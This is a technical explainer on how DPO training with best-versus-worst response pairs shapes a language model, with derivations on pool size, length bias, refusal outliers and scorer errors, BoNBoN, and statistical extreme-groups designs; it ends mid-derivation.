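# What training on best-versus-worst response pairs teaches a language model

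## How preference pairs are made and how a model learns from them

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat model. Developers take a language model that can already follow instructions, collect two responses to the same prompt, mark the better one, and adjust the model to make that response more likely relative to the other. They repeat this over thousands of pairs. If the pairs were good, the model then gives more helpful answers, though it may only give longer ones.

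People once supplied most of the labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure, annotators compared responses, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their verdicts, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Many developers now sample several responses to each prompt, have a model score them, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. These best-versus-worst pairs are easy to make, and their labels are probably right. It is less clear whether a model trained on them learns the quality that the scores were supposed to measure or some other property, such as length, that also separates the best responses from the worst.

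### From a prompt to a pair

The model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a probability distribution over the responses it might give to a prompt. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with some randomness, so sampling it N times on the same prompt usually gives N different responses. These responses form the candidate pool, and N is often four or five.

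A scorer then gives each candidate a number. Some scorers are reward models trained on earlier comparisons, and others are general-purpose language models that judge responses against a written rubric. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a rubric that adds up to five points: one for relevance, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on up to a fifth for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The researchers averaged three scores for each response because a judge's scores vary from run to run.

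The developer picks two candidates. The one with the higher score becomes the chosen response, and the other becomes the rejected response. The difference between their scores is the score gap. The standard method trains only on the prompt and the two responses, labeled as chosen and rejected, so it treats a gap of one point the same as a gap of four.

### From a pair to an update

Most methods start from a model of paired comparison that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

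$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two equally good responses each win half the time. An advantage of 1 wins 73% of comparisons and an advantage of 3 wins 95%.

RLHF fits $r$ to the comparisons and then searches for a policy with high expected reward, minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the search is unnecessary. The best policy for that objective has a known form:

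$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy, $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can practically compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference that the Bradley-Terry model needs. What is left, with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, is the implicit reward of a response:

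$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The implicit margin, $m$, is the implicit reward of the first minus that of the second, and the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the average of $-\log \sigma(m)$ over all pairs:

$$m = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

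The gradient of this loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed term on the right sets the direction of the update, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights each pair. At the start the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 once the policy orders a pair correctly by a margin of 2, and it is 0.88 if the policy has the pair backwards by the same amount. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight. One drawback is that the weight can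 also emphasize mislabeled pairs, because they look just like pairs that the policy has yet to learn.

The loss depends only on how far each response's probability has moved from its value under the reference policy since training began. Even if the rejected response starts out a million times likelier than the chosen one, the margin starts at zero. The loss has no separate penalty for drifting. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference policy.

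β sets the exchange rate between log-probability and reward. Take a margin of 2. With β = 0.1, the policy reaches it when the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million. With β = 0.5 a factor of $e^{4}$, about 55, is enough. (The larger number is less wild than it sounds, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over what may be hundreds of tokens.) A small β lets the policy travel a long way before the weights fade, and a large one keeps it close to home.

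We can work through one update on one pair by hand if the policy is small enough. Suppose a prompt allows only three responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The scorer ranked A above B, and C is not in the pair. The policy has one adjustable number per response, its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those numbers, and β is 0.1.

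Before the update, the margin is 0, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ and the weight is 0.5. For this policy, the bracket in the gradient is +1 for A's number, −1 for B's and 0 for C's. Multiplying by β and the weight gives 0.05 for A and −0.05 for B, so a step size of 10 (far too big for a real model, but convenient here) raises A's number by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5. The new probabilities are 0.326, 0.180 and 0.494. A's implicit reward is now 0.049 and B's is −0.051, so the margin is 0.10, the loss has fallen to 0.644, and the pair's weight in the next step will be 0.475.

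C hardly moved, but only because each response in this toy example had its own parameter. In a real policy, all responses share billions of parameters, so a step that makes A more likely also makes similar responses more likely, including responses to prompts that aren't in the data.

### Which two responses to keep

Four responses to a prompt can form six different pairs. An early published example of pairing the best response with the worst comes from Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, a Meta paper mainly about a different loss function. They sampled four responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They noted that pairs could be assigned in other ways, which they had not explored.

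A month later Yuan and colleagues adopted the method, using the policy as its own judge, and added a rule to discard pairs with equal scores. This rule can discard many pairs when the scoring scale is coarse. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reran the method with four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and got between 2,957 and 3,696 usable pairs per round, depending on the model.

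The argument for pairing the best and worst responses came from Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) in *West-of-N*. They were training reward models rather than chat models, and they used pools of 64 responses. An imperfect scorer will often mislabel two responses of similar quality, so they chose the pair in each pool that the scorer was most confident about. They proved that if the scorer's estimate of the preference probability is never off by more than ε, the probability that this pair is labeled correctly is at least 1 − 2ε as the pool grows. An error of at most 0.1 would guarantee at least 80% correct labels. The guarantee requires the error bound to hold for every pair, including the most extreme ones.

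Chat-model training settled on smaller pools of responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) credit the work on *SimPO* (2024) with showing that five samples per prompt already bring large gains. SimPO is a relative of DPO that drops the reference policy and adds a target margin. Xiao, Ye and colleagues describe pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one as conventional practice, though their own experiments question it.

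Best-versus-random pairs are slightly older. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, written by different models and rated by GPT-4. They took the top-rated response as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. They decided against using the lowest-rated response because they wanted more diversity and a harder training objective. A very poor response may differ from the best one in some obvious way, and once the policy has learned that difference, the margin is wide and the pair has little weight in the gradient. A random response is sometimes nearly as good as the best one, which leaves finer differences to learn but also makes wrong labels more likely. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still draws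 on the Zephyr dataset, which has 61,100 training pairs.

A threshold on the score gap can be added to either recipe. It determines which prompts contribute a pair, without changing how the candidates are chosen. Pace and colleagues kept only the pairs above a certain quantile of the scorer's confidence, and also dropped responses that the policy itself would rarely produce. Thresholding reduces coverage, because it removes prompts on which all the candidates are about equally good or equally bad.

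Developers can also skip the scoring and label responses by which model wrote them. A stronger model writes the chosen response, and the policy or a weaker model writes the rejected one. *FairJudge* (2026) builds pairs this way to train judge models. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed the variant in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. They proved that, for small β, training this way is close to plain imitation of the chosen responses.

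However, a response's origin can be a poor guide to its quality. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which trained two Cantonese models, generated two of its four candidates with an instruction to be extremely detailed and comprehensive and two with a plain instruction, on the assumption that the detailed ones would be better. For the smaller model, the judge preferred the plain candidate on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one on 19.9%, and the project went back to choosing pairs by score. Even where the stronger model is better, its habits of phrasing and layout will distinguish the chosen response in nearly every pair.

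### A recipe from October 2026

Developers still use best-versus-worst selection for new models. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe using it for a family of open Japanese models. They sampled four responses per prompt from the model they were about to train. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 10 on most prompts and for safety from 1 to 5 on a set of safety prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. When several responses tied for the lowest score, up to two of them could serve as rejected responses.

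The team kept a helpfulness pair only if its top score was above 6 and its score gap was at least 2. For safety pairs, the top score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1. The team then dropped any pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. That left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Training ran for two passes over the data with β = 0.5, well above the 0.03 to 0.1 that Pan and colleagues describe as usual.

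The minimum top score is sensible because the best of four answers can still be bad. Liu and colleagues introduced the length filter to counter length bias, and they had also told the judge not to penalise differences in the length of the models' reasoning. They evidently expected that a judge asked about helpfulness would produce pairs whose answers differ in length. The filter removes the pairs with the largest differences, but a chosen answer 1.4 times as long as the rejected one still passes.

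### What the label leaves out

A surface feature, such as length, is a property that the policy should not learn to favor or avoid but that may predict which response won. Intended features, such as correctness and helpfulness, are the ones the pairs are meant to teach. The label on a pair marks one response as better without recording why, so it does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature.

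In a simplified policy, the log-probability of a response is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of its features: whether it is correct, how many words it has and how many bullet points. The bracket in the DPO gradient then reduces to the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and each weight changes in proportion to the difference. If the chosen response is correct, with 400 words and six bullet points, and the rejected one is wrong, with 250 words and no bullet points, the update increases all three weights. A later pair whose chosen response is correct but shorter than the rejected one would partly reverse the increase in the weight on length. Over a whole dataset, the updates for a surface feature cancel out only if the feature is larger in the chosen response about as often, and by about as much, as it is in the rejected one.

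Pan and colleagues reach a similar point without assuming anything about features. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and treat the two as independent draws. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Quality affects this formula only by influencing which responses are chosen and which are rejected. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response that is twice as likely to appear as chosen than as rejected would gain a factor of about a thousand over one that appears equally often as either. Real training runs move toward that minimum but stop far short of it.

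In an early study by Yuan and colleagues, a model's average response more than doubled in length over two rounds of DPO on best-versus-worst pairs. GPT-4 preferred the later versions of the model, but the researchers conceded that length might be part of the reason.

*CantoneseLLM v2* gives a plainer example, in which the developers used preference pairs to repair a model that had stopped writing out its reasoning. They ranked four candidates by a composite of judge scores, the language of the reasoning and length. They kept pairs whose scores differed by at least 1.0 and required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. The repair largely worked, as the smaller model began to reason again and its benchmark average rose from 48.99 to 59.18. But the benchmark's instructions also called for a single-letter reply, and the share of answers that complied fell from 70% before DPO to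 10% after it. The developers could trace this to their selection rule, which favoured length and gave no credit for following instructions. A scorer that favours longer answers can produce pairs that teach the same preference, but then there is no explicit length rule to trace it to.

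## What picking the two extremes does to the training signal

Pairing the best response in a pool with the worst widens the difference between them in everything the scorer rewards. In the simplest case, surface features gain no more from this than quality does, and the size of the pool does not affect what the policy learns to favor. Real pools and networks often violate the assumptions behind this case, though some violations matter much more than others.

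### The policy that the pairs point toward

Fix a prompt, and let $F(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than $y$. A response is the best of N when the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability $F^{N-1}$. It is the worst when they all score higher. Any of the N samples could fill either role, so the chosen and rejected responses have the densities

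$$\pi_w = N\,F^{\,N-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \pi_l = N\,(1-F)^{N-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

With pools of five responses, a median response appears among the chosen responses at 31% of its rate under the reference policy, and equally often among the rejected ones. A response at the 90th percentile appears among the chosen responses at more than three times its rate under the reference policy, and almost never among the rejected ones.

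These densities ignore the chance of sampling the same text twice. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability, which simplifies to $(F+\pi_{\text{ref}})^N - F^N$ for the best of N. The two versions hardly differ for long responses.

The theorem of Pan and colleagues given earlier turns these densities into a policy. Two particular responses, $a$ and $b$, are enough to show why it holds. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, the data contain "a beats b" in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$ and "b beats a" in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss on this pair is lowest when $\sigma(m)$ equals the share of cases that $a$ wins, which makes the implicit margin the logarithm of the ratio between those two products:

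$$m = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

The policy in the theorem satisfies this for every pair at once. With the densities for the two extremes, it becomes

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{F}{1-F}\right)^{(N-1)/\beta}$$

With five samples and β = 0.1, the exponent is 40. The probability of a response at the 60th percentile would then rise by a factor of 11 million relative to a median one, and that of a response at the 90th percentile by a factor of about $10^{38}$. If there were finitely many responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, the exact formula would make the second-best response about $10^{-15}$ times as likely as the best. In effect, the target is a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response.

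A less extreme target would need a very large β. If scores vary continuously, the formula defines a proper distribution only when the exponent is below 1, which requires β above 4 with five samples. At β = 8, the exponent is 0.5 and the resulting policy would beat the reference policy 75% of the time. The LLM-jp-4 recipe, with four samples and β = 0.5, has an exponent of 6, which is lower than 40 but still far above 1.

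Real best-versus-worst pairs also violate the assumption of independent draws, and correcting for this makes the target more extreme. If the chosen response were the best of one pool of five and the rejected response were the worst of another, the chosen one would score lower only when everything in its pool scored below everything in the other, which happens once in 252 times. Those rare reversals keep the margins finite. When both responses come from the same pool, the chosen response always scores higher. The loss on a pair then keeps falling as its margin grows, and a policy flexible enough to order every pair correctly has no finite optimum.

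*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes the same problem for preference data in general. If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero. According to the paper, β can slow the approach to this solution but cannot change it. The solution also doesn't guarantee that good responses become more likely, because the loss depends on ratios and the policy can satisfy it while making responses like the chosen ones rare as well.

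In a real run, how far the policy moves depends on the number of steps and the learning rate, and its direction depends on which features the network can use to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The loss is a poor measure of progress. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. An update can improve the ordering of two responses in the data while shifting the policy's overall probability toward worse responses that the data do not contain.

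Large pools add to this problem because they leave the middle of the distribution out of the data. When N is 200, a median response almost never enters a pair. Pan and colleagues prove, in an analysis that treats each response's update separately, that a response absent from the comparisons gets no signal. In a real network, its probability changes, but only through the features it shares with the extremes.

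### When the size of the pool makes no difference

Suppose that the scores and features of the responses to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution, and that the policy is the simplified one in which log-probability is a weighted sum of features. Put the score $s$ on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The list of features, $\phi$, then splits into a part that follows the score and a part that is independent of it:

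$$\phi = \mu + c\,s + e$$

Here $c$ holds the covariance of each feature with the score, and $e$ is whatever the score does not account for. The developer chooses the pair by score alone, so the selection has no effect on $e$. The difference between the two responses is

$$\phi_w - \phi_l = c\,(s_w - s_l) + (e_w - e_l)$$

The second term averages to zero, so the two responses differ on average by $c$ times the average score gap. A larger pool widens that gap, which increases the separation on every feature by the same factor.

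At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so the first update is proportional to this average difference and points in the direction of $c$ at any N. The direction of the final optimum doesn't depend on N either, though its size does. Part of each pair's margin comes from the score gap, and the rest is noise from the $e$ terms. Because the loss is convex, zero-mean noise can only raise it. The best weights therefore give a given sensitivity to the score with as little noise as possible, which makes them proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}c$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The vector $\Sigma^{-1}c$ contains the coefficients from an ordinary linear regression of the score on the features.

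Suppose a scorer's ratings correlate 0.6 with quality and 0.4 with length among responses to the same prompt, and that quality and length are uncorrelated. The table gives the average gaps in standard deviations.

| Pool size | Score gap | Quality gap | Length gap | Pairs with a longer chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 76% |
| 8 | 2.85 | 1.71 | 1.14 | 80% |
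| 200 | 5.49 | 3.30 | 2.20 | 95% |

The last column is also the accuracy of always guessing that the longer response won, regardless of content. For a pool of two, this accuracy equals $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(0.4)/\pi$, or 63.1%. For larger pools, it is the average of $\Phi\big(0.4\,g/\sqrt{2(1-0.4^2)}\big)$ over the possible score gaps $g$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The quality gap is 1.5 times the length gap in every row, so the policy learns to trade one for the other at that rate whatever the pool size. The last column is therefore not evidence that large pools teach length. The policy learns what the scorer rewards, and if the scorer gives too much credit for length, a smaller pool will not correct it. The same is true of any rule that picks pairs by score alone. With five samples, pairing the best response with a random one of the other four, instead of the worst,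 cuts the average score gap from 2.33 to 1.45 but leaves the ratio of quality to length the same.

Picking the extremes can still change how far the policy moves. Compared with pools of two, the first update is about twice as large with pools of five and nearly five times as large with pools of 200. With the same number of steps and the same learning rate, best-versus-worst pairs may therefore increase both response length and quality more than random pairs do. A fair comparison of two selection rules would match the runs on some measure of overall change, such as quality gained, before comparing response lengths.

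When features overlap, it is a little ambiguous which ones the scorer rewards. Suppose a scorer gives credit for thoroughness and none for length itself, but the two have a correlation of 0.5, so thorough responses tend to be longer. The first update follows the raw covariances, so it increases the weight on length by half as much as the weight on thoroughness. The final optimum follows the regression coefficients and puts no weight on length. A run that stops early therefore keeps some of the preference for length that a longer run would have removed. N can also affect the path between the first update and the optimum, though it doesn't change the first update or the optimum.

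A related problem arises if the policy has no usable feature for what the scorer rewards. For instance, a small model may be unable to tell correct proofs from incorrect ones, and training will then partly reinforce length instead of correctness. This can also happen at any pool size.

### What breaks the simple case

Some responses differ sharply from the rest, as when a model that nearly always answers occasionally refuses, switches language or gets stuck repeating a phrase. Suppose that 2% of samples are refusals and that the scorer always ranks them last. The rejected response is then a refusal whenever the pool of $N$ responses contains at least one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^N$. That is 4% for pools of two, 10% for pools of five, 73% for pools of 64 (the size Pace and colleagues used for reward models) and 98% for pools of 200.

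Here pool size does alter the direction of learning. When the pool grows from two samples to 200, the average gap grows by a factor of 4.9 on a normally distributed feature and by a factor of 25 on refusal. Relative to the other features, refusal therefore counts about five times as much in the first update as it does with pools of two. With 200 samples, nearly every pair contrasts an excellent answer with a refusal, so the model can learn little from the dataset about the difference between an excellent answer and a mediocre one.

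The effect is much smaller at the pool sizes developers normally use for chat models. Going from two samples to five raises the relative weight of refusal in the first update by about 18%. But this figure may understate the influence of the rejected response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that, because the logarithm is concave, lowering a small probability changes the loss more than raising a larger one by the same amount, so the rejected response can come to dominate the update. If the combined probability of the two responses falls, the lost probability goes to responses outside the data.

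Best-versus-worst selection takes responses from both ends of the score range, so it is also exposed to rare scoring errors at the top. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase or layout that makes a reward model score it far too high. Such a response would be the chosen one in 0.5% of pairs drawn from pools of five and 18% of pairs drawn from pools of 200.

Whether large pools select for quality or for errors depends on how often large errors occur. In an experiment with artificial scores, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) added a random error to each response's true value and kept the response with the highest total from pools of up to 65,536. True value had a standard deviation of 2, and the error had a standard deviation of 1 in most versions. When the error was normal, the selected response's true value kept rising as the pool grew. The joint-normal result predicts this, because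 true value then makes up four-fifths of a high score on average, however high the score is. When the error followed a Lévy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, the selected response's true value never rose much above zero.

Real scorers probably fall between these two cases, and you can't tell where from their average accuracy. A reward model that agrees with people on 90% of ordinary comparisons may still be wrong about the strangest 1% of responses. This matters little in a pool of five, but it matters a great deal in a pool of 500, which will usually contain several of those responses.

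The simple case also assumed that the policy can represent the scorer's reward exactly. A network normally can't, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then finds the closest reward the policy can express, with closeness weighted by how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Changing which pairs enter the dataset can therefore change the reward DPO finds, even with unlimited data and labels that follow the true preferences perfectly.

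Their example has three responses, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number, θ. The probabilities of the responses are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so all three are equally likely at θ = 0, and raising the first response's probability always lowers the second's. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO correctly learns to favor the first by increasing θ. But this makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. At θ = 0.5 the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.88.

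Best-versus-worst selection would avoid this failure because it would mostly compare the second response with the third, which would move θ in the opposite direction. At θ = −0.5 the average reward is 2.20. The example shows that pair selection in general can cause problems, though the extremes happen to be the right pairs here. The policy in the joint-normal case could not represent the score exactly either, but the unexplained part of each feature was independent of the score, so no choice of pairs by score could bias the result.

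Finally, a network may stop learning once an easy feature fits the labels. This can happen in DPO because a pair's weight falls as its margin grows. Once one feature alone gives a pair a margin of 4, the weight is only 0.018, and the pair's other differences have almost no influence on training.

Researchers first studied this effect, gradient starvation, in image classifiers and toy classifiers. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a network trained to tell dogs from cats in pictures where the dogs had been brightened and the cats darkened. The network learned to use only brightness. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports a smaller demonstration, in which a two-layer network classified points on a plane. The network used both coordinates when the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, but only the horizontal coordinate when a slight shift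 of the points removed the overlap.

That small shift illustrates what a larger pool does to preference pairs. In the earlier example, the longer response loses in 37% of pairs with pools of two, 24% with pools of five and 5% with pools of 200. A policy that relies on length gets these exceptions wrong, so they still provide a training signal for other features. With five samples, a feature correlated 0.4 with the score still has many exceptions, so length alone is unlikely to remove that signal. A feature with no exceptions, such as refusal when the scorer always ranks it last, can remove it at any pool size in the pairs where the feature appears.

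*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), a theoretical analysis of DPO, concludes that DPO tends to learn first the behaviors whose chosen and rejected responses are easiest to tell apart, and may give low priority to subtler behaviors that matter as much. Under this analysis, the easy behavior need not be a surface feature. If correct answers are easy to tell from incorrect ones, the model will learn correctness early too. Later DPO experiments examine whether "core" or "spurious" features have more influence on the model.

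### Training toward a finite target

One way to avoid an optimum at infinity is to change how the rejected responses are sampled. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, start from a desired policy $\pi^*$ and work out which pairs would lead DPO to it. If the chosen responses come from the reference policy, the rejected ones should come from

$$\pi_l \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi^*}\right)^{\beta}$$

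Substituting this into the theorem of Pan and colleagues gives back $\pi^*$. In a synthetic test with a known target, Won and colleagues found that DPO converged to it and that several rival losses did worse. Some developers want the two responses as far apart as possible, while others want them to differ only slightly. Won and colleagues propose the formula as a way to resolve this dispute, because they argue that the right distance depends on the target.

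Suppose the target is a policy that answers as well as the best of five samples. According to the formula, at β = 0.1 the density of rejected responses should be proportional to $F^{-0.4}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which puts the average rejected response at about the 38th percentile and the average chosen one at the 50th. In best-versus-worst pairs from pools of five, the averages are the 17th and the 83rd. The chosen response would outscore the rejected one in only 62.5% of the ideal pairs, and most developers would regard the rest as labeling errors. With a small β, DPO needs those reversed pairs to determine how far the policy should move from the reference model.

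A second way is to keep the extremes and put the target in the loss. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) is still the strongest case for training on best and worst samples. The goal is to train a policy that gives in one attempt the kind of response a user would get by sampling N times and keeping the best.

The best of N samples from the reference policy beats a fresh sample from that policy $N/(N+1)$ of the time, or 89% for N = 8. The KL divergence of the best-of-N distribution from the reference policy, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.20 for N = 8. The best-of-N distribution is a good training target because no policy with the same divergence can win much more often.

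Gui and colleagues calculate that best-of-N's win rate is always less than one percentage point below the highest possible for the same divergence, with the largest gap at N = 2. The gap is small because win rate depends on a response only through $F$, its rank among the reference policy's responses. The policy with the highest win rate multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{kF}$, for some constant $k$, while best-of-N multiplies it by $N F^{N-1}$. Both factors rise smoothly with rank and have a ceiling.

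Best-of-N makes a far milder change than the DPO target does with the same samples. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-N, under strong assumptions, as an exponential reweighting by reward whose strength grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$. In the DPO target, the exponent is proportional to $(N - 1)/\beta$.

To train toward best-of-N, Gui and colleagues needed to know how far apart it places the two extremes. Relative to the reference policy, its log-probability for the best response exceeds that for the worst by $(N-1)\,[\log F(y_w) - \log F(y_l)]$. Averaged over pools, this comes to

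$$(N-1)\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

which is 8.3 for pools of five and 18.15 for pools of eight. Their contrastive loss is the squared distance between this number and the policy's own log-ratio, so it penalizes a policy for separating the two responses too much as well as too little. DPO has no such stopping point. At β = 0.1 a log-ratio of 18.15 is an implicit margin of 1.8, at which each pair still has a weight of 0.14 and training continues to push the responses apart. One weakness of the squared loss is that it applies the same average target to every pair, whether the scores in the pool were far apart or nearly equal.

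The contrastive loss controls only the difference between the log-probabilities of the best and worst responses, so a policy trained on it alone could meet the target by making both responses less likely. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Gui and colleagues therefore added a second term that trains the policy to imitate the best response. They call the combination BoNBoN.

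The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on one dialogue task and one summarization task, with eight responses sampled per prompt. BoNBoN reached high win rates with little change in average length. DPO and a related method, IPO, needed much larger changes in length to win as often, in some cases nearly doubling it. The estimated KL divergence did not reveal these differences, so a developer who monitored only divergence would have missed them.

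The comparison suggests that extreme pairs need not make a model verbose, and that an objective without a stopping point can. It is weaker evidence about reward models that prefer longer responses, because best-of-8 sampling barely changed length in these tests, so this reward model cannot have scored long responses much higher. With the correlation of 0.4 used above, keeping the best of eight would lengthen responses by about 0.57 standard deviations, and a policy that imitated it faithfully would learn to do the same. The same reward model also labeled the pairs and scored the results, so a policy that learned its mistakes would have been scored as improving.

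BoNBoN did less well in experiments by Amini and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews and compared several methods at many settings. They looked for runs that no other run beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Of those runs, 4% used BoNBoN, 42% used DPO and 50% used the group's own method. With average reward in place of win rate, BoNBoN's share was 7% and DPO's was 10%. DPO had some advantage, since it trained on six responses per prompt and BoNBoN on two. On a summarization task, both methods were competitive at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but their performance dropped sharply at 0.75 and 1, where a policy samples its less likely responses more often.

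## What statistics says about comparing only extremes

Statisticians have worked out much of what researchers gain and lose by comparing only extremes. In an extreme-groups design, a researcher measures everyone on one variable, keeps only the people with very high or very low scores, and studies a second variable in those two groups. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, cite an early example published in 1900, in which Alfred Binet compared the 5 most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the 6 least intelligent. Best-versus-worst pairs have the same structure. The scorer's number determines which responses are kept, and the features of those responses, such as length and correctness, are the outcomes.

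### Why researchers leave out the middle

The usual reason for comparing only extremes is cost. *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed* (Fowler, 1992) explains that the design suits studies in which the first variable is cheap to measure and the second is expensive. For example, a questionnaire might take ten minutes and a clinical interview half a day. If the budget covers 100 interviews, interviewing people with the highest and lowest questionnaire scores will reveal a relation more reliably than interviewing 100 people picked at random, because the scores in the extreme groups differ more.

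Feldt (1961), in *The use of extreme groups*, worked out where to put the cutoffs. Taking a smaller share of the sample from each end moves the groups further apart but leaves fewer people in them. If each group holds a share $p$ of the sample, and $h$ is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff, the power to detect a weak relation rises with $h/\sqrt{p}$, which peaks when $p$ is about 0.27. The best share changes little with the strength of the relation. According to Fowler, Feldt's optimum is 27% at each end for a correlation of 0.10 and 23% for 0.80.

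Suppose 200 people have filled in the questionnaire and the relation is weak. Interviewing only the outer 27% at each end takes 108 interviews, and comparing the two groups' averages then detects the relation about as well as a correlation computed on 162 randomly chosen people. Interviewing all 200, splitting them at the median and comparing the halves does only as well as a correlation on 127. Alf and Abrahams (1975), in *The use of extreme groups in assessing relationships*, did better than either by correlating each person's own score with the outcome, instead of reducing the score to "high" or "low". The same 108 interviews then do as well as 189 randomly chosen ones, so interviewing the 92 people in the middle would have added little.

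Geneticists defend the design on similar grounds. *Extreme sampling design in genetic association mapping of quantitative trait loci* (2019) found in simulations that sampling 20% to 40% from each tail could be as powerful as analyzing everyone, at least when the effect was fairly large. All of these results concern whether a relation exists, and Feldt himself warned against using the design to judge how strong the relation is.

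### Why the relation looks stronger than it is

Take two normally distributed variables, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with a correlation of 0.30 between them. Keep the outer 27% at each end of the first variable. The cutoff is at $x = 0.613$, where the curve has a height of $h = 0.331$, and the variance of the first variable among the people who remain is

$$u^2 = 1 + \frac{xh}{p} = 1 + \frac{0.613 \times 0.331}{0.27} = 1.75$$

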